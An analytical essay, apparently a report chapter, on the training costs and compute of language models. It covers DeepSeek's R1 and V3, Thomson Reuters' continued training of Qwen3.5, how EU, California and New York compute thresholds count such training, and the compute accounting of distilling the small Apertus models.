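DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was hiding how many chips it had. The cost appeared in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1 took 147,000 H800-hours on 512 chips, again priced at $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
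|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, a first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero began as V3-Base, which is V3 after pretraining but before post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, describes its training. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. Simple programs checked the answers, and training made the model more likely to produce those that scored above the average for their question. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on an American school mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

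But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on these and another 200,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

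Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that the first stage alone cost about $1 million, five times the true figure. It had assumed that the model generated 65,536 answers at every step, but the real number was 512. That error alone would have made the estimate over a hundred times too high, but Epoch AI partly offset it by also assuming that the chips would be as busy as in pretraining. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI thought, the chips ran at little more than 1% of their peak speed. If the answers were twice as long, the chips still ran at under 3%. R1's training was cheap because it required so little computation, and a developer with better software might have done it for less.

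The $294,000 figure for R1 excludes the cost of V3-Base, which was 19 times as much. It also excludes trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, which gave DeepSeek the confidence to try the method at full size. DeepSeek also reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1 and used V3 to grade some of the answers that went into R1's training.

V3 also depended on the R1 series, because DeepSeek used outputs from an early, then-unreleased R1 model to improve V3's reasoning in post-training. The 5,000 chip-hours reported for V3's post-training cannot include the training of that early model if it took anything like R1-Zero's 101,000. Because V3 and R1 share costs, their published totals are more informative when added together, at about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also added the two totals, and noted that the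 sum was still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models had reportedly cost.

### The $1.6 billion estimate

Four days after Nvidia's shares fell, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for operating them. Other reports give $1.3 billion for the servers, including Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025), which appeared a day after the SemiAnalysis article. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of the article, which now gives $1.6 billion.

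SemiAnalysis reached its figure by estimating how many chips DeepSeek could use and what the servers for them would cost. heise's *DeepSeek* gives the breakdown:

| Chip | Number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | bought before the American export restrictions |
| H100 | 10,000 | grey market |
| H800 | 10,000 | made for China |
| H20 | 30,000 | made for China after the rules tightened |

The A100s belong to High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and funds DeepSeek, which bought them in 2021, two years before DeepSeek existed. The evidence for the other chips is thinner, and Patel and colleagues present the numbers as their beliefs. They are more confident that spending on hardware was "well higher than" $500 million. CNBC's headline, *DeepSeek's hardware spend could be as high as $500 million*, presented that minimum as a maximum.

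The $944 million operating figure is almost $16,000 a chip. Electricity for an H100 and its share of the server costs less than $1,000 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, so the figure probably covers several years and includes data-centre space.

Even if every number is right, the estimate covers all 60,000 chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek share, while DeepSeek's figure covers only V3's training run, which used 2,048 of them for 57 days. The two companies keep the chips in several places and use them for trading, serving customers and research as well as for training. Half of the chips are H20s, which have much less computing power than the H800 but plenty of fast memory, so they suit inference better than training.

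### Charging the whole fleet to one model

Deccan Herald's headline gives the cost as "$1.3 bn, not $6 mn", which counts the full price of the company's servers as the cost of training V3. Over five years, 60,000 chips provide 2.6 billion chip-hours, and training V3 used about 0.1% of them. That share of SemiAnalysis's estimate is $1.7 million for the servers, or $2.7 million with operating costs. If the chips were idle half the time, the share would double to $5.4 million, close to the $5.6 million figure that the estimate was supposed to discredit. An H800 costs more than the average chip in the fleet, so the true share would be somewhat higher, but still far below a billion dollars.

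DeepSeek's large stock of chips must have made research much easier. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone could supply enough chip-hours in a year for more than 60 runs of V3's size. One could object that DeepSeek would never have produced V3 without this capacity for experiments, and that dividing by chip-hours ignores it. But the cost of the experiments can be added to V3's total by estimating how many chip-hours they used. No sensible rule would include chips used to trade shares or answer customers' questions.

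### Reading the run's price as the price of becoming DeepSeek

The opposite mistake is to think that anyone with $5.6 million could have done the same. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* went further and treated R1's $294,000 as refuting a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that training a model might one day cost $100 billion, although the article does mention the $6 million for the base model. R1's cost is weak evidence against that forecast, because Amodei was predicting what companies would spend to build the most capable models, whereas R1 roughly matched o1, a model that OpenAI had announced four months before R1's release.

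The $5.6 million is best read as the marginal cost of a run like V3's for a company that already had the cluster, the software, the data and a working design. DeepSeek's engineers had written their training software from scratch and had tested the main parts of the design in V2. The run also went unusually well, because they never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, and a less experienced team could hardly count on that.

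A rough estimate puts V3's development cost at $55–105 million, or 10 to 20 times the published figure. If V3's training run took between 12% and 23% of DeepSeek's spending on research compute, the shares that Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, the company spent $25–45 million on compute to develop the model. Patel and colleagues put the staff at about 150 and report that DeepSeek allegedly offers promising candidates more than $1.3 million. At an average of only $200,000 each, salaries would add $30 million a year for one to two years of work. The estimate counts all salaries toward V3, which overstates its share because some staff were working on R1 and other models.

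Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but that the company had to raise billions from Amazon and Google because it also had to pay for experiments, data and staff. V3's final run was several times cheaper than Sonnet's. This is an impressive result, but the gap is much smaller than the one between $5.6 million and the billions that American companies were raising.

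A newcomer in China would also have needed access to the chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

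## Continued training from existing weights: Thomson 1 and the EU's counting rules

DeepSeek could train R1 for $294,000 because it already had the weights of V3. When a developer publishes its weights, other companies can also start from them and pay only for further training. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, further trained two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. They put the cost of the final training run for the larger resulting model, Thomson-1.0-Large, at under $450,000.

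### From Qwen3.5 to Thomson

Thomson-1.0-Large began as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Alibaba had already trained it to follow instructions and to reason. Training a finished model on new material tends to erode what it learned earlier, so the team mixed in examples of old skills and repeatedly ran small samples of public tests to see which abilities were getting worse.

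The team first briefly realigned the model's values to a public set of principles, which produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. They then continued pretraining on filtered and partly rewritten text. In preference training, they gave the model pairs of answers and trained it to be more likely to produce the better one. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, in which other language models graded its work, partly on whether the sources it cited supported its claims.

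Thomson-1.0-Large averaged 78.5 across the 24 scores its developers report, compared with 73.0 for Qwen3.5 and 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the comparison. The average somewhat overstates the improvement over Qwen3.5, because ten of the scores are for legal work and leaving out a single test of political neutrality, on which Qwen3.5 did badly, reduces the gain from 5.5 points to 3.7. The score for coding, which the team did not target, fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

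The $450,000 is about 1% of the total development cost, which Chen and colleagues put at roughly $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments. Most of that paid for research and engineering that the company can reuse, so a second model should cost much less.

### Chips × time × speed × utilisation

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developers of models trained with a great deal of compute, so they need a way to count it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two. One is the familiar rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and the other starts from the hardware:

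C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed and U the fraction of that speed they achieved. For Thomson's continued pretraining, 128 of Nvidia's B200 chips ran for 1,021,968 seconds, or almost 12 days. Each can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed they would have performed 2.94 × 10²³ FLOP. The team estimated that they achieved 85% of full speed, which lowers the total to 2.50 × 10²³.

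| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP at full speed | FLOP at estimated utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.94 × 10²³ | 2.50 × 10²³ |
| Preference training, two rounds | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 0.08 × 10²³ | 0.05 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning, round 1 | 240 | 2.7 | 35% | 1.24 × 10²³ | 0.43 × 10²³ |
| Reinforcement learning, round 2 | 256 | 5.7 | 56% | 2.85 × 10²³ | 1.60 × 10²³ |
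| Total | | 20.9 | 65% | 7.1 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The chip counts for reinforcement learning include 32 chips that ran the grading models. The table omits the realignment step, which would add only about 0.1%.

Setting utilisation to 1 gives 7.12 × 10²³ FLOP, an upper limit that requires measuring only chips and time. The lower total depends on utilisation figures the team measured while training the smaller Thomson model, and the 85% looks too high. GPT-4's leaked figure was 32% to 36%, Epoch AI put V3 at about 23%, and the Commission's worked examples assume 50%. The team may have recorded how much of the time the chips were busy, which can be far higher than the share of peak arithmetic they achieve. At a uniform 30%, the total would be 2.1 × 10²³. Chen and colleagues call that assumption conservative, but the cautious assumption for a developer trying to show that it is below a legal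 limit is 1.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction. If 30% utilisation is closer to the truth, Thomson's estimate is outside that margin, but this doesn't change whether the model reaches a threshold of 10²⁵.

The compute used to train the base model is harder to estimate, because Alibaba does not seem to have published how many tokens it used for Qwen3.5. If it used 36 trillion, the number it reported for the earlier Qwen3 models, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is eight times Thomson's estimated total, or five times the upper limit.

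Thomson Reuters therefore avoided a large but not enormously expensive training run. The $450,000 works out at about $5 per chip-hour. At that price and 30% utilisation, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around $8 million, a fifth of what the company spent on development. The research behind Qwen3.5 was probably worth more. If Alibaba's research compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as its final run, as Denain and Wu's company data suggest, a newcomer would have had to spend $30–80 million on compute to reach the same starting point.

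### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be before training begins. The developer can contest this presumption by arguing that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

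The total is cumulative. The guidelines' general principle is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the exceptions matter a good deal for reuse.

| Compute used for | Included? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training earlier weights that the developer builds on | Yes |
| Writing synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer discards |
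| Writing synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. Public synthetic text is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

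Under the guidelines, a new model's total includes the compute used to train an earlier model if the developer starts from that model's weights, but not if the developer only trains on its outputs. The invented model in the first section took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write text for a student. The student's total includes the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP but none of the teacher's training compute. If the developer had started from the large model's weights instead, the new model's total would have begun at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to copy a model's behaviour through its outputs rather than build on its weights.

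Chen and colleagues conclude that neither Thomson model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold, but they count only the compute from their own training stages. Under the Commission's rule on earlier weights, they should have added Qwen's compute. Their conclusion is probably still right, because with 36 trillion tokens of pretraining for the base model, the total is about 4.1 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. Alibaba would have had to pretrain Qwen3.5 on about 94 trillion tokens for Thomson to exceed it.

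### The one-third rule

Thomson Reuters may have obligations under EU rules as the provider of a new model, even though it started from Alibaba's. The guidelines, which are not binding on courts, treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. That provider must document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it added. If the original posed systemic risk, the provider must also meet the heavier duties for such models.

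The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on a given amount of new text takes more compute in a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly.

If the base model took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, Thomson-1.0-Large's further training used about 13% of that, so Thomson Reuters would not count as its provider. This result is less secure than the one about systemic risk. Thomson's share would exceed the one-third threshold if Alibaba pretrained on fewer than about 14 trillion tokens, or 21 trillion if utilisation is set to 1. The smaller Thomson model is closer to the threshold. Its further training took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.9 × 10²³ with utilisation set to 1. If its base uses about 3 billion parameters per token and was also pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, those figures are 25% and 44% of the original compute, so whether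 the model crosses the threshold would depend on the utilisation assumed.

The guidelines set a fallback limit for companies that neither know nor can estimate the original model's compute. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, and the fallback limit for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of that. The continued training of Thomson-1.0-Large used 14 times this limit. Thomson Reuters would therefore be a provider if it could not estimate Qwen's compute, but probably not if it could. If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Thomson is far below that.

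The realignment step raises a more basic doubt about measuring a modification by its compute. Snowdon-1.0-Large took 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 210 chip-hours, or about $1,100 at the price above. Its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score for resisting adversarial prompts fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Later training brought the second score back to 93.4. The modification used roughly a 7,000th of the base model's estimated compute, yet a regulator would surely want to know if a powerful model's safety changed that much. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

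### California and New York

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about the models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Thomson Reuters's revenue is well over $500 million, but its models are far below the compute threshold even when Qwen's training is included.

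SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This seems to include inherited compute in the model's total, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A company that adds a little training to another firm's large model has not used that much itself, so it could argue that the duties do not apply to it. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 65 times what Thomson used.

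New York first took a different approach. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute. The law defined compute cost as the price of the final training run at average American cloud rates, much like the measure DeepSeek used for V3. A distilled model with a training run the size of V3's would have been just above the $5 million threshold. Most newcomers would still have been exempt, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models.

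In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that removed the distillation clause and aligned the bill with California's law. She had objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definition of a frontier model, including the sentence on later training. Neither state now has a rule that assigns any of a teacher model's compute to its student model.

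### Are compute thresholds still useful?

Compute is only a proxy for what regulators want to know, which is how dangerous a model could be. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives largely practical reasons for using it anyway. More training compute generally produces a more capable model. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold also spares universities and small companies. Renting the hardware for the invented run in the first section, which was slightly above California's threshold, cost $168 million, so nobody will cross that threshold by accident.

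The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it covers less and less as methods improve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at 16 months, while *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates nine months. At those rates, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train when California enacted its law in September 2025 would need 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ by January 2027.

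Reuse makes the problem worse, because a developer can acquire capabilities without repeating the training that produced them. Thomson 1 is a fairly mild example, because most of its ability came from Qwen3.5, whose compute the EU would count, and it improved mainly in legal work, not in capabilities a regulator would call catastrophic. Distillation is harder for the rules to handle, since the teacher's training compute isn't counted in the student's total anywhere.

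Defenders of thresholds reply that the number should only be a first filter that triggers closer examination, and that governments should revise it regularly. The laws partly provide for this. The Commission can change the EU's threshold and add other measures of capability. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. In AGORA's text of SB 53, the legislature also acknowledges that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

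Revising the compute threshold deals with rising efficiency better than it deals with reused weights. Lowering California's threshold to 10²⁴ would cover Thomson, if the law counts Qwen's compute, but it would also cover many harmless models and no longer spare small developers. Counting inherited compute, as the EU already does, addresses reuse more precisely. But it works only if the first developer discloses its total compute, and outsiders have to guess that total for the model Thomson Reuters built on.

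## The Apertus small models: dividing a teacher's cost among its students

The European and American rules leave a teacher's training compute out of its student's total. The small Apertus models from Switzerland show how much difference this makes, because their developers published nearly everything needed to calculate the compute used. The Apertus project, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025, along with their training data and code. In *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) describe Apertus-v1.1, three smaller models that they distilled from the 8-billion-parameter one and presented in May 2026.

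### How a student learns from a teacher

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 131,000 for Apertus. Ordinary pretraining compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text. From "The cat sat on the mat", the model learns only that "mat" was right. A teacher model might give "mat" 50%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%, so a student trained on those probabilities also learns which other words would have been reasonable.

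Training works by reducing a number called the loss. When a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, the loss usually has two parts:

Loss = α × [−log q(actual token)] + (1 − α) × Σ p(token) × log[p(token) ÷ q(token)]

Here p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first part is the ordinary pretraining loss. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. A student that gives "mat" 50% and "carburettor" 20% does as well on the first part as one that copies the teacher exactly, but much worse on the second. Panferov and colleagues set α to 0.1, so their students learned mainly from the teacher.

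In the second method, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it with the ordinary loss. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so this also works through a paid chatbot service. Developers sometimes do this without the consent of the teacher's owner.

In the third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts. The teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A student trained only on its teacher's text may continue poorly after a mistake of its own, and this method trains it on text that contains such mistakes.

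The rules of thumb from the first section give the compute for each method, where T is the teacher's parameter count and S is the student's.

| Method | Teacher's FLOP per token | Student's FLOP per token | Can other students reuse the teacher's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 2T | 6S | Yes, if the developer stores them |
| Training on the teacher's text | 2T | 6S | Yes |
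| Having the teacher score the student's attempts | 2T | about 10S | No |

The last row follows the accounting in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The student uses 2S to write each token, 2S to recalculate its own probabilities and 6S to learn.

FLOP counts don't show how long a model takes to generate text. Zhang and colleagues trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters in two separate runs, one on-policy (on text the student generated itself) and one on stored text. The on-policy run used slightly less compute, 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 6.6 × 10¹⁹, but took 69 hours instead of 18 on the same eight chips. The on-policy student scored 41% instead of 30% on a broad test of knowledge, but did slightly worse on two of the three sets of mathematics problems.

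The count understates the compute used to produce the stored text because it leaves out the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote it. Generating a token with that model takes about six times as much compute as training the student on it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that students learn most from the beginning of each attempt. Starting with very short attempts and lengthening them during training cut the on-policy run to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with little change in accuracy. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) also identifies writing the attempts as the largest use of compute and reduces it by leaving them unfinished.

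### Three students of one teacher

Panferov and colleagues used the first method. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model once over 1.7 trillion tokens and stored its 256 highest probabilities at each position. All three students trained on the compressed files, which took up about 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes).

The table compares the students with models of similar size that other developers trained from scratch. The compute figures are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens and exclude the teacher's compute. Each score is a model's average on six tests, taken before post-training.

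| Model | Training tokens | Compute (10²² FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.1 0.5B | 1.7 trillion | 0.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 13 | 52.2 |
| Apertus-v1.1 1.5B | 1.7 trillion | 1.5 | 56.7 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 4 trillion | 4.1 | 54.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11 trillion | 11 | 58.0 |
| Apertus-v1.1 4B | 1.7 trillion | 3.9 | 61.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11 trillion | 20 | 60.9 |
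| Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | 86 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 8B, the teacher | 15 trillion | 73 | 65.0 |

The students roughly match their rivals with between a third and a thirtieth of the compute, but they look weaker after post-training. On five multilingual tests, the 4B student averaged 0.473, just behind SmolLM3-3B at 0.479 and well behind Qwen3-4B at 0.521. Panferov and colleagues note that the students share their teacher's weakness in mathematics and in following instructions.

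It is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from distillation and how much from better training text. The students' 1.7 trillion tokens were the ones the Apertus project had reserved, after its strictest filtering, for the last phase of the teacher's own pretraining. Training a student on the same tokens without a teacher would have separated the two effects, but the paper has no such comparison.

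### Two errors in the compute figures

The figures above differ from the paper's own. Panferov and colleagues give 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for training the teacher, whereas the rule gives 7.3 × 10²³. Their other figures, including the one for the teacher's pass over the 1.7 trillion tokens, are also about half of what the rules give. For SmolLM3-3B they list 9.9 × 10²² FLOP, but *ÜberWeb* (2026), which applies the standard rule, gives 1.9 × 10²³. The original Apertus report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that the rule predicts. Panferov and colleagues probably count a multiplication and the following addition as one operation, which would halve their figures without affecting comparisons between them.

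The other error is in the total for the whole family, which the paper's text gives as 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, although the rows of its table add up to 4.4 × 10²². The larger number must be intended, because the paper also describes the total as just under 12% of the teacher's training, and 2.4 × 10²² would be 6.5%. By the standard rules, the family took about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, with 2.8 × 10²² for the teacher's pass and the rest for the students' training.

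### One student at three prices

*Apertus* reports about 6 million chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, which works out to 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. The chips are from the same generation as the H100, and at the H100's March 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour, 10²² FLOP cost about $21,000. The table shows the cost of the 4B student under three rules for assigning it a share of the teacher's cost. The teacher's training and single pass together took 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

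| Rule | Teacher's share (10²² FLOP) | Student's total (10²² FLOP) | Rental cost | Relative to SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher free | 0 | 3.9 | $80,000 | 0.2 times |
| Teacher shared equally by three students | 25 | 29 | $610,000 | 1.5 times |
| Teacher charged in full | 76 | 80 | $1.7 million | 4 times |

SmolLM3-3B would cost about $410,000 at the same rate, so the distilled model is cheaper only if the teacher is counted as free. Qwen3-4B would cost $1.8 million, and the distilled model is cheaper than that under all three rules, though barely under the last. The choice of rule matters more for the smallest student, which costs 3% as much as Qwen3-0.6B if the teacher is counted as free and twice as much if the teacher's cost is shared.

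The result of splitting the teacher's compute equally depends on which models are counted. The teacher is also a released model that people use, and Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe a successor that started from the 8-billion-parameter model's weights and continued pretraining on 4 trillion more tokens. If the teacher, its three students and this successor split the compute used to train the teacher, and the three students split the compute the teacher used to process their training text, the 4B student's total falls to 19.4 × 10²² FLOP, just below SmolLM3-3B's 19.8. By this count, the student became the model that took less compute in October 2026, five months after its developers presented it, because another team had trained the successor. Panferov and colleagues also released compressed versions of their models, for a total of 24 sets of weights, and someone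 could argue for splitting the teacher's compute 24 ways.

For the decision Panferov and colleagues faced, the teacher's training compute should count as zero. The project had released the 8-billion-parameter model eight months earlier for its own sake, and choosing not to distill it would not have recovered that compute. The pass over the training text should count, because they made it only for the students. If the 4B model had been the only student, its total would have included the whole pass and come to 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, still a third of the total for SmolLM3-3B. Including all of the teacher's training gives the compute needed to produce the student starting with nothing.

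### How many students repay a teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the choice between distillation and direct training systematically. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. Their compute budget has three terms, given here with the usual rules of thumb:

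Total FLOP ≈ 6 × S × student's tokens + 2 × T × student's tokens + 6 × T × teacher's tokens

The terms cover training the student, running the teacher for the student and training the teacher. Including or leaving out each of the last two gives four ways to count the teacher's compute. When the teacher's training was included and there was only one student to distil, direct training always produced the better model for the same compute. If the teacher already existed, distillation produced the better model up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that, direct training caught up. A better teacher didn't always help, because a weak student may be unable to imitate a very strong one.

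In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured electricity use instead of estimating FLOP. They fine-tuned models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters from the open OLMo 2 family on a single H100, using instruction, mathematics and programming datasets. Some models trained on the original answers in the datasets, and others on either the stored probabilities or the written answers of a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

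For a single student, distillation used more energy at every size. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the original answers took 19.5 kilowatt-hours in all, while distilling it through stored probabilities took 28.4. The teacher's work accounted for 11 of those. The distilled students did finish training sooner, so a teacher whose work served enough of them could pay for itself:

Students needed = one-time energy for the teacher's work ÷ energy saved in training each student

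| Student's parameters | Training on original answers (kWh) | Training on stored probabilities (kWh) | Teacher's work (kWh) | Students needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.30 | 5.20 | 11.0 | 10 |
| 7 billion | 18.45 | 16.35 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| 13 billion | 33.15 | 30.05 | 11.0 | 3.5 |

For distillation on the teacher's written answers, the formula gives about 11, 6 and 2.4 students. The paper prints the last figure as 23, apparently a typo for "2–3".

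The formula compares energy use but not model quality. With enough reuse, distillation would have used less energy, but most of the distilled students performed worse than models trained without it. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 90% of the teacher's performance when trained on the original answers but only 78% when trained on the teacher's probabilities. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 99% and 82%.

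The mathematics and programming datasets came from Open-R1, a public project that collected solutions written by DeepSeek's R1. On those two tasks, the models trained on "original answers" were therefore learning from a much stronger model than the official teacher, and the study's energy totals don't include R1's energy use. R1's influence may partly explain why ordinary fine-tuning did so well, and it makes the study weaker evidence against distillation than it first appears.

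The same formula gives a very different result for Apertus. The teacher's pass took 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the 4B student saved about 16 × 10²² FLOP compared with SmolLM3-3B, so one student more than offset the pass. Lambert and Luccioni's students were already pretrained, and distillation cut only 9% to 17% from a short fine-tuning run. For the Apertus students, distillation replaced pretraining itself and used less than a sixth as many tokens as SmolLM3-3B. But if the one-time compute includes the teacher's own training, offsetting it would take about five students like the 4B model. Compared with Qwen3-0.6B, SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B, the three actual students saved about half as much compute as the teacher took.

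Developers can lower the one-time cost by reusing work the teacher has already done. A large model writes a huge number of attempts during its own reinforcement learning, and its developer usually has no further use for them. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a way to train students on these attempts. Imitation alone worked worse than ordinary distillation, but adding preference training closed the gap on average, and the teacher didn't have to write anything new. The paper recommends that developers publish these attempts so that people with little compute can train on them.

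If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping the 1.5 petabytes of Apertus probabilities costs $30,000 a month. Recreating them would cost about $58,000 at the rental price used above, so storing them for more than two months makes sense only if someone plans to train another student.

### Counting the text a model serves

Most developers distil a model because the student will be cheaper to run, and comparisons of training costs miss that saving. In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) account for this saving in machine translation. They trained a teacher with 209 million parameters to translate English into Icelandic, Hindi or Spanish, and distilled it into students with 65 million and 16 million parameters. They estimated the carbon emissions from training the teacher, distilling the student and translating text, including a share of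 the emissions from manufacturing the chip.

In the main experiments they charge the teacher's training to the student in full, and they note that K students could each carry 1/K of it. For a separate test with larger language models, they treat the teacher as free because nobody outside knows what its training emitted. The rule makes no difference to one important question, whether to replace a teacher with its student. The teacher's training is in the past either way, so it cancels out:

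Tokens needed = cost of distillation ÷ saving per token served

When the models translated one sentence at a time, the students made up for their distillation after 37,000 to 2.2 million tokens (a novel has around 100,000). But translation services normally process many sentences together, which uses the chip much more efficiently and helps the large model more than the small one. When sentences were batched this way, the English–Icelandic students needed between 285 million and 3.75 billion tokens. A developer who measured the saving one sentence at a time could underestimate the number of tokens needed by a factor of a thousand.

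Attieh and colleagues also compared the students with models of the same size trained directly on human translations. Both cost the same to run, so the extra cost of distillation is never recovered through use, and only better translations can justify it. Distillation sometimes improved translations substantially. On a standard measure of quality for Icelandic, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 28, and 48 after learning from an 8-billion-parameter model's translations. The 16-million-parameter student gained little for the same language.

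By the same reasoning, the 4B Apertus student saves about 8.6 billion FLOP for each token it processes in place of its teacher. It has to process 5.6 trillion tokens before these savings offset the compute used for its own training and a third of the teacher's pass. A large commercial service could process that many, but a research model may never do so. Small models have other advantages, such as fitting on a phone.

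Distillation saves compute overall when the teacher would have existed anyway and the student replaces either a much longer training run or heavy use of a larger model. It wastes compute when a developer trains a teacher only to produce one student that it could have trained directly. When the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer saves money in both cases, because the other company paid to train the teacher.

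### Reasoning models for $50 and $450

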